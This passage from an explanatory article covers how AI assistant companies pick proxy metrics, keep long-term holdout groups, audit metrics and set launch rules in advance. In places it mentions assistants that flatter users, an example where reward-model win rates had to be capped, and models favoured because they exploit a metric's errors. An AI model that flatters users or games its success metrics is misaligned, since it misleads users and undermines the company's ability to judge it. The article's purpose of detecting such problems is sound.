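Here r is the correlation between the true effects of past changes on the proxy and on the north star. Noise variance falls as the test includes more users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

Suppose an assistant company is choosing between checked completions, which have an r of 0.8, and message counts, which have an r of 0.4. In a small test, noise in the completion figure is nine times as large as the variation in true effects, because people can check only a few tasks. For message counts, the noise and the variation in true effects are equal, so message counts have the higher quality, at 0.28 against 0.25. With ten times as many users and checked tasks, completions have the higher quality, at 0.58 against 0.38. Chou draws the related conclusion that a company combining a proxy with the north star should give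 the north star more weight as the test becomes more powerful.

The best combination in the Google study had a quality of 0.30. If effects are normally distributed around zero, the paper's formula implies that such a proxy moves in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It should do better on the large, clear effects that companies usually act on, but a small rise in the proxy isn't always progress.

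Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If chance puts more enthusiasts in one group, both early use and later retention will be higher there, even if the new version does nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate this shared noise from real effects. The north star can also be very noisy. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) covers 262 large experiments on one consumer platform, where the north star, short-term profit, was the least reliably measured of 70 metrics.

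A proxy can also fail once a team targets it. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a company that finds a link between use at seven days and use at 60 days, then sends people a notification every seven days. Seven-day use rises, but it is no longer the same evidence of 60-day use that it was in the old data. An assistant that asks "How did it go?" a week after each conversation would distort the return column in the four-version table in the same way.

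### Keeping some users on the old version

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. One of the best-known examples is Google's study of search ads, where showing more ads raises revenue at once but people may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated this learning in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* by showing two groups different ads, typically for about three months, and then showing both the same ads. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from what people had learned.

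To track the learning as it happened, they also picked a new random sample each day from the people who normally saw the standard ads. They showed this sample the new ads for that day only and compared it with people who had been seeing the new ads all along. Google found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the number of mobile search ads by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

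A company could study flattery in the same way. It could give consenting users Warm for three months while others use the current version, then switch the Warm users to the current version too. If the former Warm users then rated honest criticism lower than the others did, or came back less often, the company would have evidence that flattery had changed what they expected.

A company can also catch small losses that add up by keeping a holdout group of users who get no new launches for a long time. Ten launches that each raise regret by 0.9 points would all pass a one-point limit, but together they would take regret from 8% to 17%. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, draws on a nine-year experiment with such a group at Facebook.

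An AI company would have to keep an old model running for users in the holdout group, who would miss improvements. It would also need to give them urgent safety fixes, so the group would no longer show the effect of every change. A few shorter holdouts might be more practical, each covering one major decision, such as a new reward signal.

### Checking the metric itself

A delayed survey can change a company's judgment of a version. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, for example, an early dip in wellbeing was no longer detectable at the follow-up. But surveys are slow and need many respondents. To show that regret hasn't risen by more than one percentage point from 8%, a company needs about 9,100 answers per version. At a 2% response rate, it would have to ask about 455,000 users of each version.

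The company should look at its heaviest users separately. If regret among the top 5% rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point and could still be within the company's limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work at YouTube that focused on reducing unhealthy viewing among the 5% of people most exposed to it, rather than for the average viewer. Measuring a group that small as precisely as the whole user base takes about 20 times as many users. Short tests also tend to miss occasional users. Someone who opens an assistant on one random day a month has less than a one-in-four chance of appearing in a seven-day test.

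A company can keep some measures out of training and use them to check the model, which hasn't learned to satisfy them. Usage figures served this purpose for Meta's V12 and led Meta to cap reward-model win rates. The drawback is that the company loses a useful training signal. The check also becomes less reliable if staff use it to choose among dozens of candidates, because they will gradually favor models that benefit from its errors. To limit this, the company can reserve a measure for occasional use, such as a quarterly survey that no product team sees in between.

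Reading transcripts can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. If a fault appears in one conversation in 200, reading 600 random conversations gives about a 95% chance of seeing it, and takes 30 hours at three minutes each. The severe distortions in Sharma and colleagues' data were rarer, at about one in 1,300, so the same chance of seeing one would require reading about 3,900 conversations over 195 hours. Random reading therefore suits common faults, while rare ones need a classifier to pick out likely cases. With either method, staff may read about a user's illness or marriage, so the company needs consent and strict limits on access.

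Experienced testers can also object to a model that scores well on every metric. OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o, which is the obvious argument for giving them a veto, but that is only one case, and companies rarely publish how often such testers are wrong. Testers may dislike a tone that users would enjoy, or delay a useful release on a hunch. A veto could work like Airbnb's flags and stop the launch until someone has tested the specific concern and recorded the result.

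Outsiders can check some things without a company's help, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps' farewells. But to check a metric, an auditor needs its exact definition, the raw logs and the results of tests the company chose not to mention. The definition can matter a lot, as it did for Spotify's 42%. Audits take staff time and expose private conversations to more people, and a company that picks and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one. There is little public evidence yet on whether audits of success metrics change what companies launch.

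### Can a company with many metrics excuse any launch?

Each of the four candidates beats the current version on at least one metric, so a team that chose its metric after seeing the results could justify launching any of them, including Chatty. Even if a new version has no effect on any of ten independent metrics, a team that checks them all has a 40% chance of seeing at least one false improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

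A company can reduce this problem by setting its decision rule before the test. Schultzberg and colleagues want the rule to give a decision for every possible set of results. If an improvement in any one of several metrics is enough to launch, they would also require stronger evidence for each. Rydberg warns that a team that sets limits only after seeing the results will "find a way to explain away every one".

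Publishing the limits would make it harder for a company to loosen them quietly. OpenAI already publishes some scores. On deliberately difficult test prompts, its voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for the earlier voice mode. That is a clear improvement, but readers can judge a launch better if the company also says in advance what score would stop it.

Fixed limits still leave a company some discretion. It can set them so loosely that everything passes, or change what counts as a completed task. Rydberg also treats a launch that improves its target but fails a guardrail as a judgement call. Some exceptions are reasonable, such as when an urgent security fix makes an assistant slower. The company could allow exceptions but publish how often it makes them, which limit each launch exceeded and who approved it.
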